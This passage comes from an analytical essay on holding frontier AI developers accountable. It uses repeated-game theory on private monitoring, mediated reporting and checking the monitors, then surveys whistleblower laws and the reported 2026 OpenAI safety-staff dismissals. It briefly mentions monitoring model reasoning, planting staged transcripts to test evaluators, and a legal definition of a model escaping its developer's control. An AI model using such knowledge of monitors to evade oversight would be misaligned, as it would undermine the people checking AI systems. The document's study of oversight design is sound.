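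No organization regularly inspects every frontier AI developer and rates them all on one scale. METR enters a company only by invitation, and its reports do not automatically change what a developer pays for insurance or what it may release. Evaluators have also only recently begun to work inside AI companies, so they lack the decades of experience of what goes wrong that reactor and bank inspectors can draw on.

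The companies' incentives differ too. Utilities rarely compete for the same customers, so they lose little by helping a badly run plant improve. An AI developer might win customers from a rival with a poor rating, and would worry about what the rival's staff could learn while inspecting its systems. American reactor owners must also carry insurance to operate, which gives their insurer considerable power over them. A rich AI developer that dislikes an insurer's terms may be able to cover its own losses instead.

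## How limited messages can restore coordinated sanctions

The utility executives at INPO's annual meeting could act together on confidential ratings because they all saw them in the same room. AI customers and investors have no such meeting, but a short public announcement can serve the same purpose. It becomes part of a history they all share, so nobody has to guess what the others saw. Economists have worked out how little the announcement needs to contain and under what conditions the people making it will tell the truth.

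### Two one-word reports

In the earlier example, two customers each have a confidential test that gives a bad result after 90% of breaches and in 5% of periods when the developer complies. Now suppose the customers simultaneously publish one word each, "good" or "bad", and both cancel their contracts if both words are "bad". Neither cancels alone, so neither risks the loss that stopped them before, and it no longer matters how likely they thought a breach was.

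Both reports are bad after 81% of breaches (0.9²) and in 0.25% of honest periods (0.05²). The cancellations therefore make a breach worth 10 to the developer unprofitable if they cost it more than 10/(0.81 − 0.0025), or about 12.4. If the cancellations take effect one period later and the discount factor δ is 0.9, they must cost it more than about 13.8.

Now suppose an NDA silences one customer. There can never be two bad reports, so the developer can break its promise without being punished. If everyone knows about the NDA, the customers can agree to punish the developer after a single bad report from the remaining customer. That restores the threat, but they then punish an honest developer in 5% of periods, 20 times as often as before. It is worse if the developer secretly pays one customer to report "good" every time, because the other customer has no reason to change the rule.

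Other rules are harder to defeat. The table assumes that the observers' errors are independent and that the sanction takes effect at once.

| Rule for punishing | Punished after a breach | Punished when honest | Loss needed to deter | Loss needed if one observer always reports "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both of two report "bad" | 81% | 0.25% | 12.4 | No loss is enough |
| Either of two reports "bad" | 99% | 9.75% | 11.2 | 11.8 |
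| At least two of three report "bad" | 97% | 0.7% | 10.4 | 12.4 |

A third observer is worth a lot here. The developer would have to buy two of the three, and false alarms stay rare.

All of this assumes honest reports, but the customers in the example have a reason to lie. Each gains 1 whenever both cancel, because the developer then offers better terms, so each wants to report "bad" whatever its test found. If both do, they punish the developer in every period, and it gains nothing by behaving well. Investors are instead tempted to report "good", because a sanction that hurts the developer also lowers the value of their shares. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, identified the general form of the investors' problem, which is that people will not willingly report evidence that triggers a punishment they share.

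### Why an observer would report honestly

The simplest solution is to have two people observe the same conduct. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, assumed that at least two other players observe each player's conduct perfectly. The observers publicly announce what they saw, and if their announcements differ, the group punishes them severely. An observer who expects the other to tell the truth will therefore tell it too. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003) later showed, in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, that announcements still work when observing another player lowers the observer's own payoff, even by a large amount.

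Two observers' reports will also match if they agree to tell the same lie. The method can also fail when observation is imperfect, because an honest observer may expect to be contradicted. In the example with two customers, suppose that we pay each tester a bonus when the reports agree. At an expected breach rate of 20%, a tester with a bad result thinks there is a 75% chance that the other has one too, so reporting it pays. At 5%, that chance is only 46%, and the tester would do better to report "good". Doubling the bonus for agreeing on "bad" would fix this. But if the testers are certain that the developer complies, a tester can't infer anything from a bad result about what the other found, and no bonus for agreement can make honesty pay.

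Another approach, used by Compte and by Matsushima and Kandori, removes the reporter's stake in the result. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) studies Stigler's case of secret price cuts but lets each firm announce what it observed. For any two suspects, the other firms' combined reports must distinguish cheating by one from cheating by the other. The group then punishes by shifting future profit from one suspect to the other, based only on those reports. Since a firm's report never affects its own profit, it has nothing to gain from lying. The method requires at least three firms.

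A similar scheme for AI might move a government contract from one developer to another if an evaluator that works for neither reports misconduct. The government still gets its model, so the punishment destroys little of value. The rival that would win the contract should have no say in the verdict. But an evaluator with no stake in the outcome also loses nothing by lying, so a small favour from the developer could be enough to change its report.

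### Why it can help to wait before reporting

Compte's players also save up their signals and announce them together after several periods. If an observer reports after every period and every bad report leads to a sanction, the sanction has to impose a loss of 11.8 to deter a breach worth 10. An honest developer then loses an average of 0.05 × 11.8, or about 0.59, per period to false alarms. Suppose the observer instead waits three periods and calls for a sanction only if all three signals were bad. The honest developer now loses an average of about 0.59 per three periods, or 0.2 per period. But one breach raises the chance of a sanction only from 0.0125% to 0.225%, so the loss has to be about 4,700 to deter it. Few real sanctions are 470 times as large as the gain from a breach, so in practice the delay would have to be short or the test for punishment less strict.

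The developer must not learn the results as they come in. If it learned that the first signal was good, it would know that no sanction was coming and could cheat for the next two periods. But evaluators now tend to tell the developer first, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. The help this gives the developer may well outweigh the lost deterrence.

Compte's method also assumes that the players' signals are essentially independent, which is unrealistic for a developer that can read its own logs and guess what an evaluator will find. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, showed how to do without this assumption. Everyone reports, including the player under suspicion, and the group compares each report with the others. A lie will probably look odd beside them. Obara sets the chance of a bad mark so that honest players face the same chance whatever they privately saw,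 while players who lie or cheat face a higher one.

Here is how this could work with a developer's incident log. The figures are invented.

| What happened | Evaluator finds nothing | Evaluator finds a minor problem | Evaluator finds a serious problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer complied, and its log shows no glitch | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Developer complied, and its log shows a glitch | 59% | 40% | 1% |
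| Developer broke its promise | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The developer reports whether its log shows a glitch before it learns what the evaluator found. It gets a bad mark if the evaluator finds a serious problem, or a minor one that the developer left out. If it reports a glitch and the evaluator finds nothing, it gets a bad mark 1 time in 59, which discourages it from inventing glitches as cover. An honest developer then has a 2% chance of a bad mark whether or not its log shows a glitch, so it can't tell from its log whether punishment has become less likely and it can relax. Hiding a glitch raises the chance to 41%, inventing one raises it to 2.7%, and breaking the promise raises it to at least 90%.

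Obara's method can work with only two players. But it requires the group to know these probabilities fairly well, and nobody yet knows them for AI developers.

*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) makes a weaker assumption, that for each player, some other player receives signals that statistically distinguish that player's actions. But no precise evidence exposes a lie about a private signal. If two players' reports fit together badly, neither can tell who lied, so in Sugaya's construction they stop cooperating for a long time, which hurts both. Two customers could hardly stop cooperating for that long every time their tests disagreed.

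### A mediator with secret instructions

In Aoyagi's (2005) *Collusion through mediated communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring*, players report to a mediator instead of publicly. In each period, the mediator, who observes nothing directly, secretly tells each player what to do and then privately collects their signals. Aoyagi assumes that the other players' signals, when pooled, reveal each player's action almost perfectly, even if no single player sees much.

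It would not work for the mediator to tell everyone to cooperate until somebody reports a bad signal. As with the fruit traders, a player who is sure that the other cooperated will dismiss a bad signal as an error and not report it.

Aoyagi's mediator therefore occasionally tells a player to cheat. Punishment follows only when a report doesn't match the instruction, for example when a player reports a good signal about someone the mediator had told to cheat. Suppose the mediator does this in 10% of periods and signals are 99% accurate. A player who sees a bad signal then believes there is a 92% chance that the other player was told to cheat. Reporting the signal honestly carries an 8% risk of punishment, compared with 92% for hiding it.

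Mediators of this general kind exist. Aoyagi cites a study by Maura Doyle and Christopher Snyder of a trade journal that covered the four big US carmakers between 1965 and 1995. The journal privately asked each company for its production plans up to six months ahead, published them, and went back for revisions. The journal had its own reasons to be accurate, whereas Aoyagi assumes that the mediator is honest. That assumption matters a great deal in the case of AI developers, because a government that wanted to protect a favoured company would make a poor mediator.

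### When talking is necessary

These results show that communication can be enough for cooperation, but Sugaya later showed that sufficiently patient players generally don't need it. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) asked the more practical question of how much players with a fixed level of patience can achieve without communicating, and whether they can do better by communicating.

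They measure the quality of monitoring by a number η (eta), the largest change that one player can cause in the probabilities of the others' signals by switching actions. If η is 0, the others' signals have the same probabilities whether or not the player cheats. If η is 1, at least one switch is certain to show in their signals.

Awaya and Krishna consider a player who decides to cheat in every period. Cheating brings an immediate gain, and the only thing that can make it unprofitable is the others' reaction. But they can react only to their signals, and cheating changes the probabilities of what they have seen by at most η after one period, 2η after two periods, and so on. Adding up the discounted losses, the others' reaction can cost the cheat at most

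ε = 2*M*ηδ²/(1 − δ),

where *M* is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign. So if a pattern of behaviour leaves someone with more than ε to gain by opting out and cheating permanently, players who can't talk cannot sustain it. Technically, every payoff they can reach is one that an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium of the single-round game could give. This is a joint plan that nobody could improve on by more than ε if they had to accept or refuse it knowing only the probabilities of what it would tell each player to do.

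In one example, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1, so cheating always brings an extra 1. With δ at 0.8 and η at 0.02, ε is 0.384. Without communication, the players can therefore cooperate only a little over a third of the time, and if their payoffs are equal, neither can average more than 0.768. If they can talk, each can average 1.887.

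The gain comes from comparing reports. Awaya and Krishna explain the mechanism with a starker case, in which each of two players sees one of two signals with equal probability, whatever either player does. A player therefore can't detect cheating from their own signal alone. But if both cooperate, their signals nearly always match, and if either cheats, the signals are unrelated. The players announce their signals after each period and continue to cooperate as long as the signals match.

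Suppose that honest players' signals differ 2% of the time. A cooperating player who lies raises the risk of a mismatch from 2% to 98%, and a player who cheats faces a 50% risk of a mismatch whatever they report. At δ = 0.9, each player gets an average payoff of about 1.7. Without talking, they get 0 however patient they are, because nobody can react to cheating that they can't detect from their own signals.

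Talking improves on silence under the following conditions:

- each player's own signals reveal little about the others' conduct (η is small);
- the players' signals are strongly correlated when everyone cooperates, and less so when someone cheats;
- the players are patient enough, with δ at least 0.75 in the example with three signals;
- the single-round game has no fully efficient outcome of the coarse correlated kind.

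Patience also explains why this doesn't contradict Sugaya. If δ rises from 0.8 to 0.95 in the same example, the formula gives a limit of 4.3. That is above the 2 that full cooperation brings, so the limit no longer rules anything out. An AI company that expects the next few years to decide the market is probably closer to the impatient case, where talking matters.

Evaluators illustrate the condition about correlation. If two teams both read a developer's transcripts closely, they will tend to note the same details, and a team that only skimmed them can't guess what the other wrote. Comparing their notes therefore checks whether both did the work. Awaya and Krishna also give a case with the opposite correlation, in which signals match only when both players cheat. Talking is then useless, because a player can cheat and report at random without anyone noticing. Evaluation could have a similar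 problem if both teams copied the developer's own summary or gave the transcripts to the same AI model, because their notes would match even though neither team had read the transcripts.

A requirement that reports agree exactly becomes harder to meet as the group grows. If each of several observers correctly reads a signal with two possible values 95% of the time, two of them agree in about 90% of periods, but ten all agree in only 60%. Awaya and Krishna therefore score the reports by how far apart they are, so a slight disagreement raises the chance of punishment only slightly. Their scoring rule gives honest players a reason to report accurately even when their signals often differ.

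Some experiments suggest that regular talk helps. Awaya and Krishna cite work by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues on groups that share a limited resource, such as a fishery. Groups that could talk between rounds cooperated more than groups that could talk only before the game began.

### Who checks the monitor

In these models, nobody offers an observer money to keep quiet. Jean Tirole studied that possibility in 1986, in a model with an owner, a worker and a supervisor who sometimes finds proof of how productive the worker could be. The supervisor can hide the proof but cannot forge it. The worker would pay the supervisor to hide it, so the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much to reveal it.

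A developer that stands to lose 13 from a bad verdict would pay up to 13 to prevent it. If the verdict requires reports from both of two observers, the developer has to pay only one to stay quiet. This is another reason to prefer a rule requiring two reports out of three, under which it would have to silence two observers. Fear of losing access can also keep an evaluator quiet without any offer from the developer. Paying evaluators for every breach they report would offset these pressures, but it would also tempt them to exaggerate when the evidence is ambiguous. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't exaggerate because proof cannot be forged.

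Monitors can also fail through laziness. A monitor who expects a worker always to behave well can report "all fine" without looking. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a remedy that resembles Aoyagi's secret instructions. The employer sometimes secretly asks the worker to shirk and pays the monitor for noticing. Because the monitor never knows which occasions are tests, they have a reason to look every time. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

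Planting altered records would be a much safer way to test an AI developer's evaluators than dropping a real safeguard. An independent party could insert 20 transcripts of staged misconduct among the thousand or more that an evaluator receives, then publish how many the evaluator found. The developer's staff should not choose the transcripts, because they could pick ones that are easy to spot and so give a friendly evaluator a good score.

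The best evidence on honest monitoring comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year, whom they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old rules and assigned auditors at random to the other 233, paying those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

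Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from differences between firms. Plants audited under the new rules then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

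The experiment changed several things together, so its results don't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of repeat measurements and pay for accuracy. Smoke is also easier to measure than compliance with a vague safety framework, and the plants had reason to react because a regulator that could close them was reading the audits. Still, the old system was worryingly similar to how AI developers choose their evaluators. Under it, auditors in Gujarat reported at most 12% of violations. If two evaluators each independently reported 12% of breaches, both would report the same breach only 1.4% of the time, and deterring a breach worth 10 would take a loss of around 700 instead of 12.4.

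METR refuses payment, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat, but developers still decide which evaluators to admit. A central body could assign evaluators at random from an approved pool and have another team reread a sample of the same records. Random assignment would make evaluators less afraid of losing access, because a developer could no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

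### How small a message can be

To coordinate sanctions, a message has to be public and come on a known date, and everyone must understand in advance what it will lead to. It can be very short. In the example with two customers, one word from each was enough. A single "pass" or "fail" from an evaluator they both trust would also be enough, and a "fail" could trigger automatic clauses in many customers' contracts at once. The verdict should be about a particular promise, such as a promise to have a named safeguard running before release, because a general verdict on whether a company is safe leaves the evaluator too much room to be lenient.

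A statement about redactions can be just as short. When METR states that a developer removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, readers learn how far to trust the rest of the report without learning any secrets. Suppose that 20% of reports have something important removed. If the evaluator signs the statement whenever it is true and only then, a missing statement shows that something important was removed. If the evaluator gives in and also signs half of the reports that it shouldn't, a signed report still has only an 11% chance of missing something important.

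A mediator can reveal even less by announcing only what the sanctioners should do. Suppose the two customers send their results to a mediator, who announces "cancel" if both are bad and otherwise "continue". With an expected breach rate of 10%, the chance of a breach is 97% after "cancel" and 2% after "continue". The customers still learn what they need to act together. An honest developer also benefits, because exactly one test gives a false alarm in 9.5% of honest periods, and the mediator keeps it from becoming a public rumour.

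Callisto, an American nonprofit, has used a similar rule for reports of sexual assault. It holds a report in confidence until another person names the same attacker. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic called such arrangements information escrows in 2012. An escrow for evaluators could hold each team's verdict until enough teams agreed, so no team would have to accuse a developer alone and risk losing its access for nothing.

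Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, found circumstances in which publishing only firms' total sales makes collusion possible. This challenges the reasoning of antitrust authorities, who generally allow competing firms to exchange aggregate figures, perhaps through a third party, because a total does not identify which firm cut its prices. Customers who want to use such methods against a developer should take legal advice, because competitors who agree to boycott a supplier may themselves break antitrust law. They run less of that risk if each responds separately to a published verdict.

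More information can also weaken cooperation. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed in 2018 that a cartel can sometimes earn more if its members cannot see each other's prices and sales. Each firm is supposed to stay out of the others' home markets, and detailed figures help it choose the most profitable time to enter them. A developer that saw its evaluators' findings every week might likewise learn when it was safe to cut corners. This is a good objection to giving the developer a running score, but a much weaker one to giving customers a verdict on a fixed date, and if anything it favours short messages.

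Short messages don't always contain enough information to support a sanction. A court or regulator usually needs the underlying evidence before it can impose a penalty, and an insurer setting a premium wants to know how serious a breach was. Even the single word "fail" may be hard to publish. Publishing it would not help a rival train a model, but a contract that lets the developer block any conclusion based on non-public information would still cover it.

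## Employees' confidentiality duties and the laws that override them

A developer's employees sign confidentiality agreements too, and they have more to lose than an evaluator because the company they might report pays their salary. Whistleblower laws override these agreements only for certain people who report certain facts to certain recipients. A report that meets these conditions is a protected disclosure, and the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it. These laws mostly protect reports to managers and public authorities, and rarely protect an employee who talks to METR or a newspaper.

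### What binds an employee

An AI researcher normally signs an NDA on joining a company. It covers almost everything the company has not published and still applies after the researcher leaves. Trade secret law applies even without a contract. Since 2016, US federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but legal cannot rely on this immunity.

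A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals no secret. A former employee who writes that the company is reckless, without giving details, may comply with an NDA but still breach a non-disparagement agreement.

AI companies also pay staff partly in shares that "vest", or are earned, over several years. Employees who leave or are dismissed normally lose their unvested shares. If the company is private, employees can often sell their vested shares only when it arranges a sale, so the company can still put pressure on them after they leave.

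Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, so a developer does not have to prove that an employee broke an NDA before firing them. If a law only voided the NDA, the company could still fire the employee for speaking, so an effective law must also forbid that dismissal.

### The 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and could cancel the vested equity of those who refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was satisfied or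 had signed.

After the press coverage, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity, according to a report carried by CapEdge. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reported that five senators then asked whether the company's agreements had stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators. An SEC rule already forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

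In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This last request goes furthest, and no American whistleblower law for AI companies provides that protection.

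### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

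A week later, the fired researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They denied telling the news site The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that their abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

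Each also gave an individual account of what the company had told them:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.
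- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it had not done. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, relays her statement that she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

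The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share more than the job allows, and a company can use a genuine rule as an excuse to remove an inconvenient employee. To judge between these explanations, outsiders would need to know what each researcher shared, who received it and what OpenAI's policies allowed.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 29 letter in which 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

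OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI cannot read them and the researchers cannot easily show that they were harmless.

One fear expressed in the letter has not come true so far, since OpenAI signed agreements in November with assessors including METR. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe.

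### California: any employee for a violation, some employees for a danger

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It builds on an older state law that protects employees who report legal violations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, shows that the two laws together create two levels of protection.

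Any employee can report a suspected violation of SB 53, such as a developer's failure to follow its published safety framework, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or a failure to report a serious incident to the state. Only a "covered employee" can also report a danger when no law has been broken. The statute defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include much of a company's security staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

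The danger must be specific and substantial and must result from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack directed by a person does not qualify, however large. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to be right.

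A covered employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who reported every month, and inform the board every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim if the company identified and fired them.

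An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask for a court order. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Without this rule, an employee would struggle to win even with a good case, because companies rarely admit to firing someone over a report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies.

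The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer and 1% of the maximum fine for other breaches of SB 53, so a lawsuit is the only serious threat.

SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce a contract that stops covered employees from making these reports. The rest of an NDA remains in force, so an employee may be allowed to tell the attorney general something they still cannot tell a journalist.

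SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework binding, so a precise framework also protects more employees. For example, when a company has promised to run a named safeguard before using a model internally, any employee who learns that the safeguard is off can report a violation. If the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, most of those employees would have to argue about what is appropriate before they could be sure of protection.

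### New York: danger to a single person may be enough

Since amendments took effect in January 2022, New York's Labor Law has protected people who report dangerous conduct even if it breaks no law. Before then, it generally protected only reports of an actual violation that also endangered the public. The amendments also extended protection to former employees and individual contractors. The person reporting must reasonably believe that the employer's conduct breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify.

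The report can go to a supervisor or a public body, such as a regulator, prosecutor, legislature or court. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious or the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. Someone who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can win reinstatement, lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. The law has no ban on restrictive contracts as explicit as California's, but a company that dismissed someone for a protected report could hardly defend itself by citing an NDA.

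New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates frontier developers and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. An early version of the bill protected employees, but lawmakers removed that protection before the bill passed. The act will still help whistleblowers indirectly, because it requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and the state's Labor Law protects employees who report a breach of those duties.

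### The European Union: wide coverage, but usually only for breaches

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than either state law. It protects employees, job applicants, former staff, self-employed contractors, shareholders and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for family members a real weakness, since both partners in many San Francisco households work in AI.

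The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025. The channel accepts reports in any official EU language and lets the office question people who remain anonymous. But the provision applying the directive took effect only on August 2, 2026, so for more than eight months people who used the channel could not be sure of protection from retaliation.

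A report must concern a breach of EU law, which includes a breach that is very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious unaddressed danger in a released model may be a breach. The act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A researcher who worries about an unreleased model is therefore in a much weaker position.

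National laws can go further. France, where several large AI developers have offices, also protects people who report a threat to the public interest, even if it breaks no law.

Employees can report internally or go straight to a public authority, including the AI Office. They can also go public if the authority has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They need not wait if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation or probably achieve nothing. If employees suffer harm afterwards, courts must presume it is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, and the employees are entitled to full compensation. No contract can waive these rights, and employees are not liable for breaking an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

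These rights depend on national laws and courts in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but might be unable to sue an American employer in Europe for retaliation. California's rule on reporting dangers that break no law lists the attorney general and federal authorities as recipients, but no foreign authorities.

### The proposed federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for the private sector. Existing federal laws cover particular wrongs, such as securities fraud, so they can help an employee who thinks a publicly traded developer lied to investors about safety, but not one who only fears what a model can do.

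Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they would have to prove only that they acted in good faith, not that anyone broke the law. They could report a security lapse through which a foreign entity might obtain advanced AI, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

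The bill before the US Congress (2025) would protect reports made inside the company or to regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. No agreement could waive these rights or force the employee to take a dispute to private arbitration. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to go further and forbid companies to discourage reports through confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements, as the SEC's rule does. Employees can be deterred from reporting by an unenforceable clause if they don't know that it is unenforceable.

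BillTrack50 shows no action on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it, when the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senators file many such amendments, and the Congressional Record (2026) for June 23 lists a series of them as "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate may take them up later but has not adopted them.

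Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate text was still the Armed Services Committee's version. The whistleblower amendment was then still a proposal and gave employees no rights. The standalone bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains separate whistleblower protections.

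### One warning, four recipients

Suppose a researcher at a large developer has good reason to believe that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a biological weapon that would kill thousands. The company knows about the danger and has not dealt with it, but has broken no law. The table shows whether each law would protect the researcher, assuming the law applies where they work.

| The researcher tells | California | New York | EU directive | Proposed federal law |
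| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) a manager | Yes, if a "covered employee" | Yes | No, unless they reasonably suspect a breach of EU law | Yes |
| (b) the state attorney general (in the EU, a national authority or the AI Office) | Yes, if a "covered employee" | Yes, normally after trying to tell the employer | No, unless they reasonably suspect a breach | Probably |
| (c) an outside safety group | No | No | No, unless they suspect a breach and meet the conditions for going public | No |
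| (d) a newspaper | No | No | The same as for a safety group | No |

The answer for the attorney general under the federal bill is only "probably" because the bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying whether that means only federal agencies. In California, the answer depends on the researcher's job. A member of the team that tests models for biological dangers would almost certainly qualify, but an engineer who saw the same results while fixing a server might not.

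If the researcher instead expected a smaller accident that would injure 30 people, California's SB 53 would not protect a report of it, but New York law and the federal bill probably would.

Protecting a disclosure also does not guarantee that its recipient can act on it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. In the test case, the researcher could safely warn an official who had no power to stop the company. The warning might still be useful if it prompted the official to ask questions, or if the company later broke a law and the official already knew where to look.

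A developer can allow its employees to share confidential information with an outside group. Anthropic's staff may give METR such information for its investigation of the company's incidents, so an Anthropic researcher would not breach an NDA by doing so. But this permission comes from an agreement, which the company can let expire or interpret narrowly. Neither California's law nor the federal bill lists METR among the recipients of protected disclosures, and the law does not stop a company from dismissing someone who, in its view, told METR more than the agreement allowed. Korbak's account of his dismissal concerns a conversation of this kind.

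### Contractors and outside evaluators

Developers often use contractors to test models and attack their safeguards. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving these contractors out. Someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could still argue in court that they are an employee. New York law and the federal bill cover individual contractors.

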